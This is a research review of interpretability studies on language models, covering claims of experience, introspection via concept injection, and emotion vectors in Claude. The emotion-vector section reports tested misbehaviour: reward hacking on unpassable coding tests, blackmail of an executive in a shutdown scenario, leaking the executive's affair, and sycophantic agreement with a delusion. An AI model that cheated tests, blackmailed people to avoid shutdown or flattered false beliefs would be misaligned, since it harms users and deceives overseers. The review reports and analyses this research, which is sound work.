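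A separate direction for claims of experience had a cosine similarity of 0.17 to 0.44 with the disclaimer direction. The similarity would be close to −1 if disclaimers and claims of experience were opposite ends of one scale. It may be positive because both directions include whatever separates talking about oneself from other text. Suppressing disclaimers also did little to increase claims of experience. Adding the experience direction made these claims more common in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, where they were too rare to give a reliable average.

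Other evidence also suggests that chat training affects self-reference differently in Qwen. According to the LessWrong post *LLM self reference language in multilingual vs English*, training Llama and Mistral to follow instructions made their attention patterns on questions such as "Who are you?" more like those on factual questions. In Qwen, the two patterns stayed distinct. The evidence in the post is suggestive, by its own description. The post attributes the difference to Qwen's multilingual training data, but the families differ in many other ways that could explain it.

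### Claims of experience under self-referential prompts

With the template in place, a prompt can also make chat models claim to have experiences. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to focus on their own focusing and feed their output back into their input. After each model replied, they asked it what, if anything, the "direct subjective experience" was at that moment. Another language model judged whether the answer reported an experience.

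Each model went through this 50 times, and through three controls. The model first wrote about Roman history in one control, wrote about consciousness as a concept in another, and got only the final question in the third. Six of the models reported experience in 66–100% of trials after the self-referential prompt and in at most 2% in any control. The pattern also held for four other wordings of the prompt.

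The results for the seventh model, Claude 4 Opus, cast doubt on the measure. The judge counted all 50 of the model's answers as reports of experience when the final question was asked alone, and 82% when it followed Roman history. Yet Berg and colleagues' sample answers for these two controls express uncertainty. In one, the model writes that it "cannot identify a clear subjective experience". Either the samples are not typical or the judge counted uncertainty as a report of experience.

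Besides having a different subject from the controls, the self-referential prompt also tells the model to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", an instruction that none of the controls contains. A standard disclaimer is an explanation of that kind. The LessWrong post *Claude and performative uncertainty* gives a similar interpretation of the results, in which denial or affirmation depends on whether the prompt happens to bypass the disclaimer. A control that told the model to focus on a candle flame, with the same ban on such explanations, would show how much self-reference contributes.

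Berg and colleagues argue that the reports are not just a performance, because the models' descriptions were alike across families. They asked each model for five adjectives about its current state and compared the answers using a separate model that turns text into vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.657 after the self-referential prompt and 0.628 after a prompt about Roman history. This small gap may come from the self-referential prompt's wording, since "present", "disciplined" and "self-referential" appear in both the prompt and typical answers, as does "focus" or "focused". Berg and colleagues also calculated their very low p-values as if the 9,591 pairs of answers were independent, although the pairs come from only 139 answers.

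Berg and colleagues looked for evidence inside Llama 3.3 70B using a sparse autoencoder. They steered the model with random combinations of two to four features labelled as deception or role-play. After the self-referential prompt, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when these features were suppressed and in 16% when they were amplified. They argue that if claims of consciousness were role-play, amplifying the role-play features should have made such claims more common.

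This argument depends on the feature labels being accurate. To support the labels, Berg and colleagues report that Llama answered 44% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. They give no score for the unsteered model, so suppression may not have made it more truthful. They also report no test with unrelated features, which might have had a similar effect.

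Alternatively, suppressing the features may generally weaken what the model learnt in chat training, including its disclaimers. Berg and colleagues tested this by asking for violent, sexual and other content that chat training discourages. Suppression produced no more of it, with average ratings of 1.00 to 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. This counts against a general loss of training, but suppression strong enough to remove a disclaimer may still be too weak to overcome a refusal. Suppression also produced no claims of experience after any of the three control prompts, so the features affected such claims only when the prompt had already made them likely.

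Berg and colleagues do not claim that the models are conscious. They acknowledge that a model could produce such reports by imitating human writing without representing the imitation as role-play, in which case its deception features would not detect it.

### Do truth probes contradict the denials?

If models were lying when they denied being conscious, a good truth probe might detect it. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, looked for this in seven models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Their main set had 51 questions about consciousness, which they asked about humans, language models in general and "you".

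They trained the probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. Some training prompts instructed the model to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the facts, as did some of the prompts used to train von Klinski and colleagues' new probe.

| Average probability of "yes" | Humans: model / probe | "You": model / probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.16 / 0.09 |
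| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

These figures come from a logistic regression probe, which agreed with the models' denials in all three families. When a prompt forced Qwen3-32B to say that it was conscious, this probe still gave "yes" a probability below 0.35. A difference-of-means probe was much less stable, and its probability for "yes" rose from about 0.15 to 0.77. On negated questions, such as whether it is true that "you" are not conscious, the difference-of-means probe and a third kind of probe gave "yes" an average probability below 0.5. Kaiser and Enderby trust logistic regression more because it was also more accurate on held-out factual questions.

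That accuracy may not carry over to questions about consciousness, because truth probes often fail on new kinds of statement. The probe also agreed with the models when they seem to have misunderstood the question. GPT-OSS 20B has no senses, but it answered "yes" to 71% of a set of questions about its hearing, touch, smell and taste, and so did the probe. The model may have taken "you" to mean the user, as Qwen3-32B sometimes did in its written reasoning. If the probe's output follows such a misreading, it can show at most that the model's answer matches the model's own interpretation of the question.

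Larger Qwen3 models were also more likely to deny being conscious, with the average probability of "yes" falling from about 0.47 in the smallest model to about 0.12 in the largest. This pattern did not hold in Llama, where the smallest model had the lowest average probability of "yes".

Kaiser and Enderby suggest two ways to reconcile their findings with those of Berg and colleagues. The "deception" features may track compliance with chat training, in which case suppressing them changes the model's answer without revealing a hidden belief. Or models may represent themselves as conscious only after a self-referential prompt, which none of the 51 questions included. Kaiser and Enderby plan to run their probes after Berg and colleagues' prompts. If the probes then marked claims of consciousness as true, the researchers would still need to rule out that the prompt had changed how the model interpreted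 the question.

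## Can models report what is going on inside them?

A model's claims about experience are hard to check because nobody knows the right answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead asked Claude models whether someone had just changed their activations, which a researcher can know. In this method, called concept injection, the researcher steers the model along a known concept's direction and asks whether the model notices anything.

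### Concept injection and four criteria

Lindsey found a direction for "bread" by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the direction at one layer, from just before this question to the end of the reply, and added nothing on control trials.

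Lindsey calls a report introspective if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on that state. A model trained to call itself a transformer is accurate, but it would give the same answer whatever its activations were.
- **Internality.** The influence does not pass through the model's own output. A model that infers its obsession with bread from the sentences it has just written fails this criterion.
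- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the state before describing it. If steering towards "love" merely makes "love" the likeliest word after "I am thinking about", the model fails.

Injection tests grounding directly because the researcher controls the model's internal state. To test internality, Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect. A model that answers "yes" is not simply repeating the injected concept "bread", so some step must turn the injected disturbance into an answer, but Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not identify that step.

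Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and correctly naming the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so choosing the best layer cannot explain the 20%. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Random vectors had to be longer to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100.

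The explanation in the prompt affects how well a model reports an injected concept. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies hinted at the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injection to the model and inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as its own reply. Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to judge what it meant to say, but the injection may only have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation.

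### Detecting without naming

Three groups repeated the injected-thought test in large open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 500, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used 32.

| Model | Study | Injections detected | False alarms | Detected and correctly named |
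|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 0 of 30 | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 0 of 50 | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Singh and colleagues | 10.9% | 0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Singh and colleagues | 0% | 0% | – |

Lederman and Mahowald took their figures from the best layer for each measure and left out incoherent replies. Macar and colleagues took theirs from a mild injection. Singh and colleagues also found the effect in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B.

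When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to choose a common, concrete and pleasant word. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen3's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, whereas a model with partial access to it should produce near misses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Correct guesses may come from the steering itself, which makes the injected word more likely.

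Two further experiments support this. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word. In Qwen3, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, still without false alarms. In the second, they stopped steering before the reply began, and Qwen3 identified the concept much less often.

Macar and colleagues found a similar division inside Gemma. Detecting an injection depended on MLPs about 70% of the way through the model, while naming the injected concept relied mostly on other components in later layers. Some features responded to injections along many different directions and suppressed the "gate" features that made the model answer "no" by default.

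But detection varies by concept. At twice the strength used for the table, Gemma detected 242 of the concepts about 66% of the time on average and the other 258 about 9%. Using only the concepts' directions, a classifier could distinguish the two groups with 76% accuracy. "Content-agnostic" therefore describes the models' guesses better than their detection of injections.

Some of the detections in Qwen3 may also come from a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions. At many layers, the model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so Lederman and Mahowald looked more closely at layers where this did not happen. At one such setting, Qwen3 still reported the feeling of having hands in 29% of trials and said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so this tendency does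 not explain the whole effect.

### The effect of wording and training

Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of the prompt in Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B. The original wording produced no false alarms, and neither did a version that claimed injections were rare or one that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The last result makes it unlikely that the models claim a detection just as an excuse to mention the concept.

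Two wordings increased false alarms and lowered detection in both models. One gave no explanation and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The other gave hints by describing an injection as a strong association or something "on the tip of your tongue". A version that required a fixed answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen3.

A prompt can also lead a model to report a signal that its answers usually omit. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied the injection, but when they applied its output matrix to activations from intermediate layers (the logit lens), they found clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to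 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Qwen3 and Llama. On trials where the models answered "no", the middle layers favoured "yes" much more than on control trials.

The document also helped the model name the injected concept. The information its guesses carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where perfect identification among nine concepts would be 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). Lederman and Mahowald object that this test does not show whether the model recognized the concept or the steering merely made its name more likely.

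Training after the base stage strongly affects the yes-or-no answer. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of injected trials and 42% of control trials, so its answers did not distinguish between the two. Macar and colleagues then tested the public versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, from each stage of training. The detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false-alarm rate after training to imitate good replies, and 9.8 points above it after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies.

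To find out what made the difference, the researchers trained the imitation-stage model further themselves. After training on preference pairs, its detection rate was 14.4 points above its false-alarm rate, but the gap was only 0.6 points when the labels were shuffled. When the model only imitated the preferred replies, its detection rate was 13.5 points below its false-alarm rate. So comparing better and worse replies seems to matter. It may teach the model to answer "no" unless something overrides that answer, which would fit with base models lacking the gate mechanism. Removing the refusal direction also increased detection, with a modest rise in false alarms.

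### Injections and odd prompts

Singh and colleagues question whether these reports show anything specific to internal states. They first examined an older test, in which researchers label texts by the model's own activations and ask the model to predict the labels from examples. A classifier that read only the initial token vectors, before any layer had run, predicted the labels as well as the models did, so success on this test does not require access to internal states. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe that defines the labels on randomly shuffled categories, which broke the link with the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level expected from always guessing the most common label.

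This criticism does not apply to concept injection, where the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues instead ask whether models detect injections specifically or react to anything unusual. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept but its activations were unchanged. Gemma reported an injected thought on 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection.

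The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the model could answer only that a thought had been injected or that none had, and a prompt that emphasizes an obsession with sushi does, in a sense, insert a thought. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, manipulation through the prompt, but none of the models reliably distinguished it from injection.

Llama 3.1 70B did not treat them as the same, however. With one wording of the three-option question, it gave these answers:

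| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injection | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama often mislabelled injections as prompt manipulation, which supports Singh and colleagues. But it reported some kind of interference on 78% of trials with injections, 45% of trials with manipulated prompts and 34% of control trials. If it detected only that something was odd, the injections must have seemed much odder than the manipulated prompts. The test would be fairer if both disturbed the activations equally strongly.

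### Locating an injection

Asking where an injection happened avoids a general bias towards "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports that this bias explains all of the increase in "yes" scores after injection in the small open models tested, though larger models may differ. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), models could also identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, but only when the injection was in an early layer.

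In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the visible text fixed and injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not take clues from its own reply. The table averages results over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing among the ten positions would score 10%.

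| Model | Correct position after injection | Correct "none" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These scores are high partly because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a separate calibration test. The labels also mattered. When the digits were shuffled, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

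In all three models, Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, with different roles. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported any position. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" helped select which position it reported. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the model usually reported the router heads' position. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed the report even when the router heads carried the position.

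Locating an injection may still be an easy task. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OLMo 3 32B could identify which of nine sentences contained an injected vector with four times the norm of a typical activation. Early in training, a linear probe found the sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. The architecture carries a trace of the injection to later tokens, so a model can learn to report the location without any general ability to inspect its own processing.

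The finished base model located 89.6% of injections at the first layer but only 37.7% at the seventh, so one failed test is weak evidence of what a model can do. This model also had no preference training, which Macar and colleagues found necessary for a useful yes-or-no answer. The two results are compatible because choosing among nine sentences requires only a comparison, while answering "yes" or "no" requires a well-placed threshold. The small Qwen model that answered "yes" to every logic question also lacked such a threshold.

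### The part of a concept that a model can name

Anthropic's work of July 2026 concerns naming. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that a model can put into words. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(layer ℓ)

This matrix describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer, at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying it by the model's output matrix gives each token a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Murphy and Brostow compared such directions across model families.

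Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across many such swaps, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

They then split ordinary concept vectors, made much as Lindsey made his, into a combination of 16 word directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. After they rescaled both parts to the same length, swaps using the word-direction part succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the relevant word directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

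The 93% of a concept's vector that lies outside the word directions had very little effect on what the model named. This is more informative than the effect of the word directions, which influence words partly because of how they are defined. The result could explain how a model detects an injection without being able to name the concept, because most of the vector might disturb the activations without making any particular word more likely. Injecting only that 93% and asking whether the model detects anything would test this.

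Gurnee and colleagues also ran an injected-thought test, but they supplied the start of the answer, in which the model claims to have detected a thought. Without an injection, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they injected a word's direction into the user's message, the model named that word in most trials. The injection did not make the model say the word earlier in its reply, so it did not just make the word more likely throughout. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) ran a similar test on models that are not ordinary transformers. With injections eight times as long as the average activation, Mamba-3 named the injected word in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron in 93 of 99. Both experiments test only whether the model can name the injected word, because the researchers supplied the claim that it had detected one.

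### What recurs across families

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no sign that eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could detect interventions. Their reports separated real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where chance is 0.5. The information was present in the activations, since linear probes detected the interventions with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the intervention strength. A model fine-tuned for the task got all 200 test trials right, so the test could detect the ability.

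Zou and colleagues' models also had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the difference in results. They had selected layers, strengths and concepts that worked, and they asked for a position, whereas Ferrara asked whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer to Ferrara's question every time, so it failed to report the change. But its stated confidence still separated real interventions from sham ones, with an AUROC of 0.647, so a constant answer does not rule out an effect on the model's output.

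Models in more families can detect an injected concept than can name it correctly. Given a suitable prompt, chat models from the Claude, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families report some injections with few or no false alarms, although Qwen2.5-72B does not. Correct naming is rarer in the open models, and much of it may come from the steering itself. Models name the concept correctly more often when researchers supply the claim of detection for them, and this holds even for some models that are not ordinary transformers.

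It is still unclear whether the detections are introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector was unusually long. This rule would meet Lindsey's first three criteria without representing anything about the model's own processing. Length alone cannot explain Zou and colleagues' results, because their models did worse than chance at locating injected random vectors of the same length. A detector tuned to certain kinds of unusual activation could still explain those results.

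## What are emotion vectors, and what do they do in Claude?

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to the concept of one emotion, such as fear or pride. The most detailed study of these vectors is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, from Claude's developer, Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether they affect the model's behavior.

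### How the vectors are made

The researchers started with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or an eviction notice, for a total of about 205,000 stories. They instructed the model never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through things like actions, bodily sensations and dialogue.

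They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is the average over its stories, μ(e), minus the average over all the emotions:

v(e) = μ(e) − (μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(171)) / 171

Each emotion vector is a difference of means. The researchers chose the labels in advance and trained no autoencoder to find the vectors, so some later papers are wrong to call them sparse-autoencoder features.

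Each emotion vector compares one emotion with the others, not with neutral text. A score of zero on the "afraid" vector therefore means about as much fear as in the average story, not an absence of emotion. Most of the 171 emotion words name unpleasant states, so the average story is rather unhappy.

The last step removes variation unrelated to emotion. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote emotionally neutral dialogues about topics such as programming and geography. The researchers found the directions along which the activations on these dialogues varied most (their principal components), took enough of them to account for half the variation, and projected them out of each emotion vector. Ablation does the same calculation on the model's activations. The projection made scores less noisy from one token to the next, but the main findings were the same without it. The projection can only remove confounds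 that also vary in neutral dialogues, so if Claude gives nearly every frightened character trembling hands, trembling will remain part of the "afraid" vector.

### Meaning or wording?

To check that the vectors respond to more than emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. In another, the user's dog has died. The researchers measured activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The messages tended to score highly on the vector for the intended emotion, but all 12 also raised the "loving" vector, perhaps because Claude was about to give a sympathetic reply.

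Avoiding the emotion's name is a weak control, however, because a story about desperation can leave out the word and still be full of debts, lawyers and pleading. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the method with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it usually appears near. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each story, ignoring their order. Anthropic has not released its stories, so he used 709 that another model, Qwen2.5-7B, had written for 12 emotions under the same prompt. On topics held back for testing, the word averages separated each emotion from the other 11 with an AUROC of 0.84–0.88. A direction made from the emotion word alone reached 0.75–0.80.

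A better test is to change only a number in a message. In one example, a user has taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell as the dose became dangerous. In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants more tablets. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg made no systematic difference in early layers but raised the "terrified" score in later ones, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. The user expresses no fear in either version, so the scores cannot simply reflect the user's mood.

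Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot explain results like these. The results still leave some doubt about whether the emotion label is right, because a signal for danger, or for an upcoming warning, would also rise with the dose.

Negation gave a similar pattern across layers. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion both produced a positive score at the emotion word. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had dropped to almost zero.

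### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is). When valence is plotted from left to right and arousal from bottom to top, emotions form a rough circle called the affective circumplex. Excitement is at the upper right, calm at the lower right, sadness at the lower left and fear at the upper left.

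Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the main directions along which their 171 vectors differ. The first accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence across the 45 emotions with ratings. The second accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. The model's emotion concepts therefore roughly reproduce the circumplex, but more than half of the variation lies outside these two directions. For example, anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but their vectors form separate clusters.

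The researchers do not find this surprising. They think a simple text-embedding model applied to the same stories, or even to the emotion words themselves, might show a similar structure. They treat the result as a basic check on the vectors.

### Preferences

Stronger evidence comes from steering. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose one activity from every pair, shown in both orders, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted scored 2465, putting data into tables scored 1374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

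Activities that scored higher on the "blissful" vector tended to have higher Elo scores (r = 0.71), and those that scored higher on the "hostile" vector tended to have lower Elo scores (r = −0.74). These correlations partly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The researchers classed 16 of the 64 activities as unsafe or misaligned, such as planning a terrorist attack. For the other 48, the correlations calculated from the published scores are only about 0.5 and −0.5.

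The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Elo scores normally keep the same overall average, so the unsteered half would shift by the same amount in the opposite direction. On the usual scale, if two activities were equal before steering, one steered with "blissful" would then beat the unsteered one about 92% of the time, and one steered with "hostile" would beat it about 3% of the time.

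Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. Vectors whose scores had correlated more strongly with Claude's preferences also changed those preferences more when used for steering, and in the same direction (r = 0.85). They did not compare these effects with those of random directions, but arbitrary disturbances should not raise and lower preferences in line with the earlier correlations. The 35 results are not independent, though, because an emotion's pleasantness predicted much of its vector's relation to preference (r = 0.76). A single valence direction shared by all the vectors could produce most of the pattern.

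It is also unclear whether steering changed Claude's preferences or its reading of the options. The preference experiment used a strength of 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. When the researchers asked Claude to describe the fraud activity while steering with "blissful" at 0.3, it called the activity "delightful and heartwarming". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and described brightening someone's day. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of the text. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from Claude choosing an activity it had misread.

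### Cheating and blackmail

The experiments on misbehaviour used much weaker steering, with added vectors at most a tenth as long as a typical activation. The first concerned reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by a trick that defeats the test's purpose. Claude wrote code for seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, it had to add up lists of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so Claude could pass with a formula that gives wrong sums for other lists.

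Across the seven tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to +0.1. With the "calm" vector, it fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range.

In the blackmail test, Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that it would be wiped in seven minutes and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 for this test because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test and never resorted to blackmail.

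The table gives the share of attempts in which Claude cheated on the list task and blackmailed the executive in this scenario.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Cheating | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 100% | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports the 22% blackmail rate for this one scenario, although Anthropic's summary gives it as the rate across a suite of scenarios. It therefore should not be taken as a general rate, even for the early snapshot.

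The effects are large, and reversing the steering direction reverses them, which is hard to explain as general damage to the model. But "desperate" and "calm" are not independent tests. The word "desperate" is among the tokens that the "calm" vector suppresses most, so steering away from "calm" is partly steering towards desperation.

Steering could also affect behavior through the text the model writes. A model pushed to write that it is about to die may then act like a character in that situation. This could plausibly explain the blackmail, where the steered reasoning describes the threat as the model's only chance to survive. It fits the cheating less well, because in the researchers' example of cheating under "desperate" steering, the reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Steering away from "calm", however, produced outbursts in capital letters along with the cheating.

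Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so valence alone does not explain the results. Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. With "angry", blackmail peaked at a steering strength of 0.025 and then declined, but only because at higher strengths Alex revealed the affair to the whole company. Revealing the affair does not count as blackmail, so a lower rate of blackmail does not always mean better behaviour.

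### Flattery and harshness

Steering with the same vectors also affected sycophancy. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with conversations in which users make claims that are very unlikely to be true. In one, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. It called the paintings a gift when steered with the "loving" vector at +0.1, and rejected the belief more bluntly at −0.1.

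Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" generally increased sycophancy, and steering away from them reduced it but made replies harsher. So steering towards "calm", which reduced cheating and blackmail, also made Claude more likely to agree with a user's delusion. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest either aiming for a balance or training the model to separate warmth from agreement.

### Emotion at each token

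The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the text at that point, whoever it belongs to, so the "desperate" score does not measure how desperate Claude is during a conversation. While Claude reads the executive's plea to keep his affair secret, the score reflects the executive's desperation. It later rises again as Alex plans the blackmail, and drops when Alex returns to ordinary emails.

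To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages that Claude would be expected to answer with a different emotion from the user's. The emotion scores at the end of the user's message were barely correlated with those at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11). The scores at the colon predicted those during the reply better (r = 0.87) than the scores at the end of the message did (r = 0.59).

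Sofroniew and colleagues studied dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other speaker's emotion. Steering with the second set often made Claude react to the emotion. For example, the "other speaker is afraid" direction made it offer reassurance. Both sets were much the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two generic characters, so neither was specific to the assistant.

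They also searched directly for a lasting emotional state, using dialogues whose introductions stated a character's emotion. In some, the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. A probe trained to identify the emotion from the character's words was right 39–83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But the passages from ordinary documents that scored highest on this probe had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learnt quirks of its training data.

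Difference-of-means vectors for hidden emotions were easier to interpret, but they did not reveal a hidden state either. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "emotion deflection" vectors because they seem to represent covering up an emotion that the situation suggests. Steering with them made a character deny the emotion. The hidden-anger vector became more active as Alex wrote its politely worded threat, but steering with such vectors had little or no effect on the blackmail rate.

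None of this rules out a lasting emotional state. A transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens, so it does not need to carry an emotion through every activation. The assistant's emotion could also be stored in a form that a linear probe misses.

Later training changes how strongly the vectors are active. Just before a reply, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active in Sonnet 4.5 than in its base model, while "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active. The shift was similar for neutral and difficult prompts (r = 0.90). The comparison used the same vectors for both models, so it depends on the vectors having the same meaning in each.

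### Functional emotions and the main objections

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has functional emotions. By this they mean patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion, and that are driven by the model's representations of emotion concepts. They say this does not imply subjective experience. They also note that human emotions involve a body, usually last for some time and belong to one person, whereas the model uses the same vectors for Claude, the user and characters in a story. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophy paper, similarly describes the evidence as concerning emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

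Because Claude wrote the stories used to derive its own vectors, they may capture how Claude writes about desperation, clichés included, rather than a broader concept. Sofroniew and colleagues respond that the vectors were also most active on fitting passages in large collections of other documents, and that steering did not make Claude describe events from the stories. They acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

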